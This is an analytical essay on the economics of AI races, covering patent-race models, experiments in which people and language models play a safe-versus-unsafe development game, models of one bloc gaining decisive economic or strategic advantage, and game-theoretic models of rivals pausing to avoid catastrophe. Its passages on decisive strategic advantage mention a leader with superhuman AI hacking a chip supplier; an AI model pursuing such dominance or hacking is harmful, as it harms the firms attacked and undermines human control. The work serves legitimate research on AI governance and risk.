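A lead in one race changes what the next race is worth. Economists often assume that innovation is step by step, meaning that a follower must catch up with the leader before it can go ahead. Fudenberg and Koh note that Aghion and colleagues built this assumption into a model of economic growth in 2001.

When one firm is a step ahead, it will be two steps ahead if it makes the next innovation, and the firms will be level if the follower makes it. What each firm stands to gain or lose depends on how fiercely they compete for customers. The table includes only their annual profits after the next innovation.

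| | Profit of each firm if level | Profits if two steps apart | Leader's stake | Follower's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fierce competition | 5 | 60 and 0 | 55 | 5 |
| Gentle competition | 40 | 60 and 10 | 20 | 30 |

When competition is fierce, level firms undercut each other until they earn almost nothing, so catching up gains a follower little, while pulling away from a rival is worth a lot. Level firms earn comfortable profits when competition is gentle, which gives the follower more to gain. In general, the leader has more at stake than the follower if the two firms' combined profits are higher when they are far apart than when they are level.

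In Vickers's model of a sequence of patent races, intense competition in the product market can lead to one firm becoming increasingly dominant, while milder competition can lead to what he calls action and reaction, in which firms keep overtaking each other. So a market that looks very competitive today may end up with one supplier.

This changes if a follower can lose more than its profits. In the row for fierce competition, if being two steps behind means domination by the rival, a loss of 100, the leader's stake is still 55 but the follower's is now 105. Rivals who fear subjugation may therefore keep a race close in conditions where firms would let the leader pull away. This assumes that the follower can still close the gap through effort.

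### Do people race like this?

All these results assume equilibrium play, and the ones about quitting also assume that rivals reason backwards correctly and expect each other to do so. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 341 people online to play a small AI race in pairs. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them 1.4 more that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it averaged nine rounds.

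The player ahead at the end got 100, and tied players got 50 each. A player who won or tied could then lose everything. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 90 percent, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 each, compared with 59 each for two who always chose Safe.

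Fernández Domingos and Han worked out the equilibria among four simple strategies. With a maximum of 10 or 60 percent, both players choose Unsafe throughout. With a maximum of 90 percent, the only equilibrium strategy is to begin with Safe and then copy the rival's last choice, so two players using it never choose Unsafe.

People chose Unsafe somewhat more often when the maximum was 10 percent, but equally often at 60 and 90 percent, where the theory predicts a complete reversal. Their appetite for risk, which the researchers had measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either. The data supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. To fit a model in which strategies spread by imitation, the researchers had to assume that people respond very weakly to payoffs. In the best-fitting version, someone whose strategy earns 50 less than another person's adopts the better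 one with a probability of about 62 percent, not far above chance.

The rival's previous move did predict Unsafe choices. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had just done so. The effect in the paper's title is much weaker. When the researchers estimate a single effect of race position across all situations, players who are ahead are, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Falling behind is associated with more Unsafe choices only in some situations, most clearly when both players have just chosen Safe, and even there the result is borderline. These analyses were also exploratory.

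Followers have another reason to choose Unsafe under these rules. Only winners and players who tie can suffer a setback, so a player who is certain to lose can earn the extra 1.4 a round without that risk. For such a player, this would be reason enough to choose Unsafe even without a fear of falling behind.

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same two-player race with seven language models. They compared 420 of the models' trajectories (each one player's sequence of moves) with 340 from the human data. People and models never played each other. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent.

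People and models differed more in their individual trajectories than in their averages. Pham and colleagues sorted the trajectories into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's trajectories fell into three. Some models also responded to the risk much more sharply than people did. After the first round, Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, as the theory predicts at those two levels. GPT-5-nano hardly reacted to the risk.

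It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Instructions could also outweigh incentives. Describing a company's executive as very risk-tolerant instead of very risk-averse raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers' benchmark describes how strategies spread through a population, not how a prompted model chooses, so they do not treat the mismatch with theory as a failed test of equilibrium.

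The human data are evidence against assuming that inexperienced people play the equilibrium in a short race. They don't show whether followers give up, because nobody could quit and the faster option paid more right away. They also may not apply to a government or a large laboratory, which can hire people to do the backward induction.

Even so, people depart from backward induction in much simpler games. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, describes an experiment in which one student proposed how to divide a sum of money and another accepted or rejected the offer. If the offer was rejected, both got nothing. If both students care only about money, the proposer should demand nearly all of it and the other should accept. In two rounds with 42 students in Cologne, proposers demanded 65 and 69 percent on average, and the others rejected almost a fifth of the offers.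 Osborne suggests the students may have cared about fairness, or may have applied habits from daily life, where a reputation for refusing bad offers is useful.

A follower with such a habit could break ε-preemption. If the follower won't quit and the leader knows this, the leader may be in a losing race that it should quit. If the leader wrongly expects the follower to quit, both keep spending. So the exact lead at which a real follower gives up is much less certain than the general tendency of followers to slacken when far behind.

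### What favours each side

In a race for a single prize, leapfrogging changes who wins, but each patent race in Fudenberg and colleagues still ends with one patent holder, even when the follower has overtaken the leader. Catching up keeps the outcome contested only if another race follows each discovery. If a technology let its first holder block all later races, the race for that technology would be the last, and its winner would stay ahead.

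With that limit in mind, these conditions favour one side or the other:

| | Favours the leader | Favours the follower |
|---|---|---|
| How progress comes | Small, predictable steps | Breakthroughs that can skip steps |
| What rivals can see | Each other's work, almost at once | Each other's work, after a delay |
| Size of the prize | Repays only one competitor's research | Repays both competitors' research |
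| Cost of defeat to the follower | It can walk away | It faces ruin or domination |
| Value of being level | Low for both sides | High for both sides |
| Leader's present income | Already under threat from a rival close to success | Safe for now, and success would mostly replace it |

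## How economic growth can turn a lead into dominance

A follower may drop out of a race because continuing is no longer worthwhile. Or it may keep competing and still fall further behind, if the leader's technology earns money that buys more and better technology. Sytsma's model of decisive economic advantage examines the second case with two blocs, a leader and a follower. In the model, AI can do any work that people do, so a shortage of workers holds back neither bloc.

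### Three gaps that feed one another

The model tracks three gaps between the blocs. The technology gap, *x*, is the difference in how good their AI systems are. The deployment gap, *z*, is the difference in how much work those systems do in each economy. The hardware gap, *h*, is the difference in the computing capacity that runs them. Sytsma measures the gaps in logarithms, so 0 means the blocs are level, 0.25 means the leader is 28 percent ahead, and 1 means the leader's level is 2.7 times the other bloc's.

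The leader begins with a head start in all three, which lasts between three months and two years and then fades. From then on, the gaps change at these yearly rates:

$$\dot{x} = \lambda_x x + \beta \min(z, h)$$

$$\dot{z} = \lambda_z z + \rho x - \tau \max(z - h, 0)$$

$$\dot{h} = \lambda_h h + \mu y$$

Each *λ* is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks by itself. A negative *λ* means the follower catches up by copying, buying or building, and at −0.14 a gap halves in about five years. For technology, *λ* can also be positive, which means better AI speeds up AI research enough to widen the gap. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion.

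The other letters describe how one gap affects another. A bloc learns how to improve AI by running it at scale (*β*), and better AI is easier to put to work (*ρ*). A richer bloc builds more hardware (*μ*, where *y* is the income gap). If the leader's deployment gap outgrows its hardware gap, the shortage pulls deployment back (*τ*). When investment responds quickly, *y* equals *x* + *z*, or *x* + *h* if hardware is short.

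With ample hardware, the gaps shrink to zero if

$$\lambda_x + \lambda_z < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \lambda_x \lambda_z > \beta\rho$$

The first condition is that the technology and deployment gaps, taken together, tend to close by themselves. The second is that catch-up is stronger than the loop in which deployment improves the technology and better technology increases deployment. If the loop is stronger, the leader pulls away even though each gap would close if the other were zero.

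With scarce hardware, the leader can deploy more only by building more, so the loop has to run through income and investment. The conditions become

$$\lambda_x + \lambda_h + \mu < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu) > \beta\mu$$

(There is a third condition, *τ* > *λ* for deployment, but it always holds in the ranges that Sytsma considers.)

One of Sytsma's illustrative cases, the "stable gap", shows how much depends on hardware. All three *λ*s are −0.15, *β* is 0.2, *ρ* is 0.4 and *μ* is 0.05. Suppose the head start leaves the leader 28 percent ahead on each measure, which makes its income 1.65 times the follower's. If investment is quick and hardware stays either ample or scarce throughout, the equations give these results:

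| Hardware | Strength of the loop | Strength of catch-up | Leader's income after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 | About 1,500 times the follower's |
| Scarce | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 | 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015 | About 1.4 times the follower's |

A leader in this case can't stay in the first row, because its deployment gap grows faster than its hardware gap. It soon runs short of hardware and moves to the second row. The name is therefore fair, although the gap closes slowly in the long run, taking about 32 years to halve.

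This result is also sensitive to investment. If *μ* rises from 0.05 to anything above about 0.064, the leader pulls away despite the hardware shortage, so the shortage holds a leader back only while it cannot or will not invest enough to overcome it. On Sytsma's scale, that rise in *μ* is roughly an increase from 5 to 6.5 percent of national income invested in AI infrastructure each year.

Slow investment in other kinds of capital matters less. It delays the growth of the income gap, but if hardware is ample, it never makes the gap shrink instead.

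When the conditions hold, a lead of any size eventually fades, so one could say that the model rules out permanent economic dominance. In a game, the players' choices would produce the equilibrium, but neither bloc chooses anything in these equations. Parity is an equilibrium only in the sense that the blocs return to it after one gains a lead. This result depends on the size of the coefficients, which a government might want to change if it could.

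### What happened in 4,000 runs

Nobody knows the coefficients, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges, ran the model 4,000 times and recorded the income gap after 20 years. These are the results for the shortest and longest head starts:

| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap widens but stays below a hundredfold | Gap reaches a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
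| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |

A longer head start gets the leader further in 20 years but barely changes how often the gap closes, because the conditions above don't depend on the size of the lead.

To go from parity to a hundredfold income gap in 20 years, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. If it then spends a tenth of its income on hardware, its annual hardware spending is ten times the follower's entire income.

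Of the 2,024 runs that got this far, 96 percent had self-improving technology, meaning a positive *λ* for the technology gap. Another 80 relied on reinvestment in scarce hardware, and only two relied on the loop between deployment and learning. In a summary of the report, Sytsma says the median time to reach the hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-improving technology and about 14.5 years without it. The fastest cases took about three years.

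Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research, learning and hardware construction together. Under "ecosystem containment", it makes the leader's AI harder to deploy, for example by keeping it out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years.

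| Policy | Strength | With self-improving technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Much of the striking difference between the last two columns follows from how Sytsma set up the test. Even strong denial lowers the technology *λ* by only 0.06, and the random values run up to 0.5. If the value is 0.3, strong denial lowers it to 0.24, and the technology gap is still self-reinforcing. A policy that could stop automated research altogether would presumably do much better. The last column also rests on only about 80 runs.

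Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. Early action does help against self-improving technology, where strong denial works about a quarter of the time if it starts soon enough. But without self-improvement, strong denial works almost as well after a moderate delay as it does when started early, so the follower has some time to find out which kind of technology it faces.

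The follower may be unable to carry out such a policy. The leader currently has more of the tools for denial. For example, DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, had to develop its R1 model under American export controls. Sytsma imposes each policy from outside, without considering what the follower would lose by it or how the leader would respond, so the results do not show that denial would be part of any equilibrium.

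### How much the ranges decide

How often an outcome occurs in these simulations depends on how often Sytsma's ranges produce the conditions for it, so the simulations don't show that dominance has about an even chance.

The technology parameter *λ* matters most. Sytsma draws it uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five-eighths of the draws are positive. These all diverge, whether hardware is ample or scarce, because the stability conditions can't hold when the technology gap reinforces itself. The choice of range therefore guaranteed that most runs would diverge.

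About 1,500 of the 4,000 draws should have been negative. All of the roughly 840 runs that converged were in this group, and only 82 of the group reached a hundredfold gap. For someone confident that AI technology will keep spreading to followers, the model therefore gives about a one in 18 chance of a hundredfold gap, rather than one in two.

The upper limit of 0.50 comes from several estimates. The efficiency of AI software has recently been doubling about every six months, which is a logarithmic rate of 1.4 a year. Sytsma assumes that automating the research would make this four times as fast, that half of the progress matters for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after rivals copy its advances. Multiplying the extra speed, 4.2 a year (four times 1.4, minus the original 1.4), by a half and a quarter gives about 0.5.

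But this is an estimate of how much faster the leader would advance, and the model multiplies it by the existing gap to get the gap's yearly growth. If the leader advanced 0.5 a year faster, the logarithmic gap would grow by 0.5 every year, whatever its size. In the model, a gap of 1 grows by 0.5 a year and a gap of 4 grows by 2. That is a much stronger assumption than the estimates justify, at least for large gaps.

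*β* and *ρ* are even less certain. Sytsma says they have no empirical precedent and draws both at random from 0 to 1. The strongest catch-up that the ranges for technology and deployment allow is 0.30 × 0.36, or 0.108, and the product of *β* and *ρ* is larger than that in about 65 percent of draws. So with ample hardware, most draws diverge even if followers copy as fast as the ranges permit.

Another assumption favours the follower. Sytsma counts hardware as scarce whenever the deployment gap is larger than the hardware gap. If both blocs have the same number of chips, and more than they can use, the hardware gap is zero. The model then treats any lead in deployment as blocked, even though the leader has chips to spare. This probably makes the model overstate how common convergence is.

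In the model, a follower also closes the same fraction of the technology gap each year, however large the gap is. In reality, catching up may be easier from far behind, because there is more to copy. If the gap's growth rate is 0.10 when the gap is near zero and falls by 0.05 for each unit of the gap, the gap stops growing at 2, where the leader's technology is about 7.4 times as good as the follower's. Sytsma agrees that this kind of catch-up would make divergence less common and would turn unlimited divergence into a large but finite gap. That does not settle whether a follower so far behind could still compete with the leader.

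The model has only two blocs, so the follower has no one to ally with or buy from. It also assumes that institutions don't respond and that the follower never attacks, even when it fears ruin. Changing any of these assumptions could change the result, and some changes might help the leader. The model also leaves out loss of control, so every run ends with humans in control.

A run that diverges does not necessarily lead to dominance either. About 28 percent of all runs diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, and in these the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower after 20 years. Divergence would eventually matter if conditions stayed the same, but 20 years is a long time for that to happen. I would not call most of these leads decisive. They mainly show that rivals can remain close for decades even when a mathematical condition for instability holds.

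### How many years ahead is enough

A lead of only a few months might be enough for dominance if technology moves fast. Kokotajlo (2019) used this idea in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* to argue against the view that gradual progress, spread over many projects, would prevent any of them from becoming dominant.

He argued that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If AI brings something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of progress will take between 0.3 and 3 years. A lead of that length might then be decisive.

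A project can get such a lead without out-inventing the rest of the world. Suppose the world publishes 90 ideas a year, the leading project keeps another 10 a year to itself, and the runner-up keeps 8. After five years, the leader can use 500 ideas and the runner-up 490. The lead keeps growing, though the leader produces less than a tenth of all new ideas.

Kokotajlo expected spying and leaks to speed up much less than research, because people would still be doing the spying and leaking. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. Britain failed to keep its early industrial machinery secret, but he thought a whole economy was much leakier than a single AI project. He thought such a takeoff had at least a 30 percent chance of giving one project a decisive strategic advantage.

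Kokotajlo raised the best objection to his own argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that the original argument was wrong because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. In the example, the runner-up is 10 ideas behind and gains 98 a year, so it is about five weeks behind. If the world's progress speeds up tenfold, a gap of 10 ideas becomes less than four days. The leader's stock of secret ideas can therefore keep growing while its lead in time shrinks.

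If all projects kept everything secret and sped up in the same way, the leader's lead in time would stay constant. But if 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, that lead shrinks sharply. Holding a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century.

Gradual progress does not rule out a dominant project. Kokotajlo thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff might still get a decisive strategic advantage. Progress that is both gradual and mostly public comes much closer to ruling out a dominant project, but whether it stays public depends on what the leading developers choose to publish and sell.

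### Outgrowing everyone else

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms.

At present, if two countries both grow at 3 percent a year, the larger one stays larger in the same proportion. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, because a country could then turn output into more labour, which would produce more output. He models this with an economy whose growth rate rises with its size:

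$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

Suppose one economy starts with an output of 60 and a growth rate of 3 percent a year, while another starts with an output of 40 and therefore a growth rate of 2 percent. The first is 1.5 times as large at the start and, according to the formula, 6 times as large after 30 years and 51 times as large after 33. The formula gives an infinite output soon after that, so it can describe only a phase of growth. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

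Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow more like one big economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if it acted alone, other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or bloc must therefore start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks reaching that share is possible. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

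Members of a bloc that excludes everyone else might also fear being excluded later. If 51 of 100 equal partners can cut off the other 49 and outgrow them, then 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Partners who foresee this may refuse to join the first exclusion. This comes closer to an equilibrium argument than anything in Sytsma's model, since it depends on what each partner expects the others to do later. But it doesn't rule out a dominant bloc. Davidson suggests that a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, or that members might find a way to make binding commitments. A single country also has a government that can stop part of it from breaking away.

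Davidson considers diffusion the most serious objection. The leader has to discover each technology, while everyone else can copy it. Most of the world's factories, machines and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. German factories might use American AI to build advanced robots, which would then be in Germany. If one American company refused to sell, a competitor could take the business. To increase the country's share of world output, the US government would have to block sales that make the country richer, and world output would be smaller as a result.

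Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks the most likely way to do this is for a group of allies to extend existing controls on AI chips. Diffusion doesn't make dominance impossible here, but a leader has to want dominance enough to make that effort.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Kokotajlo replied that technology would spread too slowly to help other countries catch up. If the leader's technology advanced 100 times faster than normal, he argued, German engineers would still need months to take a new product apart, and it would be obsolete by the time they could make it. Davidson answered that the engineers would have AI too, and that copying should speed up at least as much as inventing because copiers start with more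 clues.

The disagreement then narrowed to how good the follower's AI would be. Kokotajlo estimated that in *AI 2027*, a scenario he calls his very unconfident best guess, AI six months behind could be about 100 times slower at research. Davidson accepted that copying might well be too slow in that case. But he expects software progress to run out eventually, after which other countries would get AI about as good as the leader's. If building robots and factories takes many more years, they would still have time to catch up.

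To become dominant, a leader would have to use a temporary lead in software to gain more than half of the world's useful machines and factories before that lead ended. Companies with something scarce to sell could delay the leader. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, might wait six months and work with the runner-up instead. Kokotajlo thought that a leader with superhuman AI could get around such a company by hacking it, buying it or hiring its suppliers. I find this the weakest part of his case because ASML's suppliers took many years to produce what its factories now contain, a point Davidson also makes.

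A single company would face an even harder version of this problem. Davidson imagines one that starts with $1 trillion of physical capital, against $400 trillion in the rest of the world, and has nine months before its rivals catch up in AI. It would have to double its capital every month to reach $512 trillion in that time. He at first expected capital to take about a year to double after AGI arrives. He later decided to start counting from a later point, when AI is much more capable. This made him think the company's chances were better than before, but he still thinks it would probably fail.

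A country with a large economic lead might still be unable to dominate others. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson replied that a large enough economic lead would probably bring technology that could disable those weapons.

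A country that was temporarily far ahead could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, and the country could claim most of the rest. If it had 90 percent of world output and took 90 percent of these resources, it would keep its share even after technology had stopped improving and followers had matched its technology.

### How long leads have lasted so far

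These arguments depend on how far apart developers are. The research group Epoch AI has measured this with an index that combines many tests of AI models. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months. After Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the leader changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

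The seven-week figure measures how long one model stays in first place, not how long a rival needs to catch up, and a company may sometimes replace its own leading model. The figures are still evidence against the idea that reaching the top now lets a developer stay there.

Countries have changed places less often. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

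Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average four months behind the best closed models between January and late May 2026. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at three months.

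The Chinese lag is already longer than 0.3 years, the shortest lead that Kokotajlo thought might be decisive. But a lead of 0.3 years could be decisive only if technology in general were advancing about 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution. His correction also implies that lags should get shorter as progress speeds up, unless the leaders do much of the research in secret. The lag of open models instead grew by one month, which is too small a change to show a trend.

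All these figures compare what models can do in tests. They leave out how widely each country uses its models and how much hardware it has, which are two of Sytsma's three gaps. They also can't include models that a company uses only internally, and a developer that followed Kokotajlo's strategy would keep its best models internal.

### Does AI research accelerate itself yet?

Sytsma's most extreme results need a self-reinforcing technology gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) says that signs of a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, have emerged over the past year. It also points out that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. In the loosest sense, it means that a technology contributes to its own improvement, which has been true of almost every technology, since people use tools to make better tools.

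The paper defines a stricter concept, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems alone can make AI progress faster and faster, without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power for training. Some writers have treated the full automation of AI research as sufficient for this, but according to the paper, that confuses two separate ideas.

AI can improve AI without setting off self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose AI does all the research, and making it 10 percent better lets it do 10 percent more research with the same chips. If the next 10 percent improvement takes 8 percent more research than the last one, progress speeds up. If it takes 12 percent more, because the easy ideas have gone, each improvement takes longer than the one before.

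Faster progress is therefore weak evidence of self-sustaining acceleration while developers keep adding computing power. Sytsma reports that the world was spending about $410 billion a year on cloud infrastructure in late 2025, a few tenths of a percent of global output. Detecting the stricter kind of acceleration would require separating the effect of better AI from the effects of the extra hardware and any extra staff. Neither the measured leads nor the share of research tasks that AI performs can separate these effects.

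Even clear evidence of self-sustaining acceleration would not show that the leader was pulling away. If both blocs' research accelerates in the same way, the follower stays the same number of months behind, though those months may represent more and more progress, which could matter greatly in a war. The leader's lead in time grows only if its research speeds up more than the follower's. This is harder to achieve when the follower can download a model only four months behind the best and use it in its own research.

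## Shared danger and equilibria in which rivals stop

Followers may give up because they are too unlikely to win, but rivals may also stop because continuing has become too dangerous for all of them. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would probably favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this remark and the reply from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh use two models to study how far rivals would hold back without such an agreement.

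### Two firms and one disaster

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that start with equal technology and advance at the same speed, so each firm's level of technology equals the number of years it has raced. Each firm chooses when to stop and cannot restart. Its profits rise with its own level and fall with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, with a hazard rate that depends on the level of the more advanced firm. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built. The risk works as if disaster struck when a firm first crossed some unknown level of technology, and all lower levels were safe.

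Suppose advancing raises a firm's profits by 20 percent a year, and the hazard at level *t* is 0.02*t*. At level 5, continuing for a moment longer increases all the firm's future profits at a rate of 20 percent a year and risks losing them all at a rate of 10 percent a year, so the firm should continue. The two rates are equal at level 10, and above that the hazard is greater. The discount rate doesn't matter, because the gain and the risk apply to the same future profits.

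A firm whose rival has already stopped would therefore stop at 10. It is less obvious that two active rivals would, since each might fear that the other will carry on. The proof works backwards from what a lone firm would do:

1. If one firm has stopped by level 10 and the other reaches it, the second firm stops there too. It has more to lose than to gain by continuing, and nobody is left to overtake it.
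2. Now suppose both firms reach level 10 while still racing. If one stops, the other sees this at once and, by the first step, also stops. The firm that stops first can therefore count on a safe future in which the two are level.
3. If that firm continues instead, it can't do better than it would by continuing against a rival that had stopped, because an active rival only takes profits from it and may prolong the danger. The first step showed that even continuing against a stopped rival is worse than stopping. So neither firm goes past 10.

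This holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. A firm might threaten to race forever whatever its rival does, but it would not want to carry out the threat once the rival had stopped. Fudenberg and Koh note that the same reasoning works for more than two firms.

They also prove that in equilibrium the race never stops before the point where a firm would stop against a rival still at the start. In this example that point is also 10, so the race stops at exactly 10 in every equilibrium.

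Level 10 is a late place to stop, because the chance of a disaster by then is 63 percent. If a rival's progress also lowers a firm's profits by 0.1 a year, each firm gains only 0.1 a year when both advance, and both would do best to stop together at level 5. That would reduce the chance of a disaster to 22 percent. But if one firm stopped at level 5, its rival would continue to level 10, so neither stops at 5.

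The result also depends on the hazard becoming large enough. If it rises only towards 0.15 and never reaches 0.2, neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain eventually. Once the hazard is close to 0.15, half of such races would end in disaster within five years. A firm without rivals would make the same choice, so the firms continue because the hazard is low compared with the profits, not because they compete.

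If both firms stop at level 10, a superhuman technology that requires level 12 is never built. If it requires level 8, both firms have it by the time they stop, and neither is ahead. The theorem limits how far the technology goes, but it doesn't guarantee that the firms finish level. When profits depend steeply on which firm is ahead, in some equilibria one firm stops early and the other goes somewhat further. Because stops are permanent, the firm that went further keeps its lead.

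### Slow news and doubtful rivals

The proof requires each firm to see immediately when the other stops and to be sure that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh relax both assumptions.

To see the effect of slow news, keep the same gains and losses from progress, fix the hazard at 0.25 whenever a firm is advancing, and let firms discount the future at 15 percent a year. With instant news both would stop immediately. For every 1 a year that a firm earns now, its future is worth:

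- 6.7 if both firms stop now
- 3.3 if both race forever
- 2.0 if it stops and its rival never finds out

If news of a stop takes a year on average to reach the rival, stopping first is worth 5.1, which is still much better than racing forever. The two choices are worth the same when the average delay is five years. With longer delays, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain, but there are still others in which both firms stop.

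With shorter delays, every equilibrium in this example ends in a stop. But each firm would like the other to stop first, because the second firm to stop gains a little on its rival before learning that the rival has stopped. Both may therefore continue for some time past the point where they should have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh show that, when delays are short, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

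In the model, news is always conclusive when it comes, and five years is long enough to make slow news look like a minor problem. A real company, however, would have to show that it was not secretly training a model, and an announcement alone could not prove that.

Doubt about the rival does more to undermine an equilibrium in which firms stop. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. Such a rival could be irrational, or it could think the danger is negligible. The table uses the same numbers to show how confident a firm must be that its rival is rational for stopping to remain an equilibrium.

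| Average delay of news | Every equilibrium races forever below | Racing forever is not an equilibrium above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 64% | 86% |
| 3 years | 68% | 71% |
| 2 years | 57% | 57% |
| 1 year | 43% | 43% |
| None | 29% | 29% |

Stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria for values between the two figures in the first two rows. With a one-year delay and 90 percent trust, two rational firms have a less than 1 percent chance of racing forever, but with 40 percent trust they always race forever, even though both would prefer to stop.

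Faster news can also keep the firms from stopping. At 65 percent trust, they can stop together if news takes four years on average, but not if it takes three. When news is slow, a firm may as well stop on the expected date, because waiting to see whether its rival has stopped would mean racing through years of danger. Faster news makes waiting less dangerous, so each firm waits for the other and neither stops. At two years, news is fast enough for a firm to stop first and expect a rational rival to follow.

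Another assumption is that the danger ends when the firms stop. If existing systems stay dangerous, stopping avoids only the *increase* in risk that further progress would bring. A firm should then stop when the proportional gain from advancing is no greater than

$$\frac{\lambda'}{r + \lambda}$$

where *λ* is the present hazard, *λ′* is how fast progress raises it and *r* is the discount rate. Say the gain is 0.2, *r* is 0.15 and *λ′* is 0.05. If the present hazard is 0.05, the formula gives 0.25 and the firm stops. If it is 0.20, the formula gives 0.14 and the firm goes on. Firms that already live with great danger have less of a future to protect, so a little more danger costs them less.

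### Slowing down and starting again

The ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* disappears if firms can pause and resume, as real developers can, because a firm that stops can threaten to start again. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms choose any speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed. Danger arises only when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the level that safety research has reached, and it continues during a pause until safety research catches up.

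Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as safety does. Suppose *g* is 0.5, the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, and the other numbers are as before: a gain of 0.2 from a firm's own progress, a loss of 0.1 from its rival's and a discount rate of 15 percent. If both firms start level with each other and with safety, the future is worth the following to each, for every 1 a year it earns now:

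| Hazard when ahead of safety | Both pace forever | Both race forever | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 10 | 12.5 | Racing is an equilibrium, permanent pacing is not |
| 8% a year | 10 | 7.7 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| 12% a year | 10 | 5.9 | Pacing is an equilibrium, always racing is not |

The boundaries are at 5 and 10 percent. In general, they are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, where *α* is the gain from a firm's own progress and *β* is the loss from its rival's. If the hazard rises with distance from safety, a weighted average of the hazards along the racing path replaces the constant hazard.

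At 3 percent, a firm can guarantee itself at least 12.5 by racing, so it won't accept 10. In the middle case, as in the RAND game, both firms prefer the cautious outcome, but neither can bring it about if its rival insists on racing.

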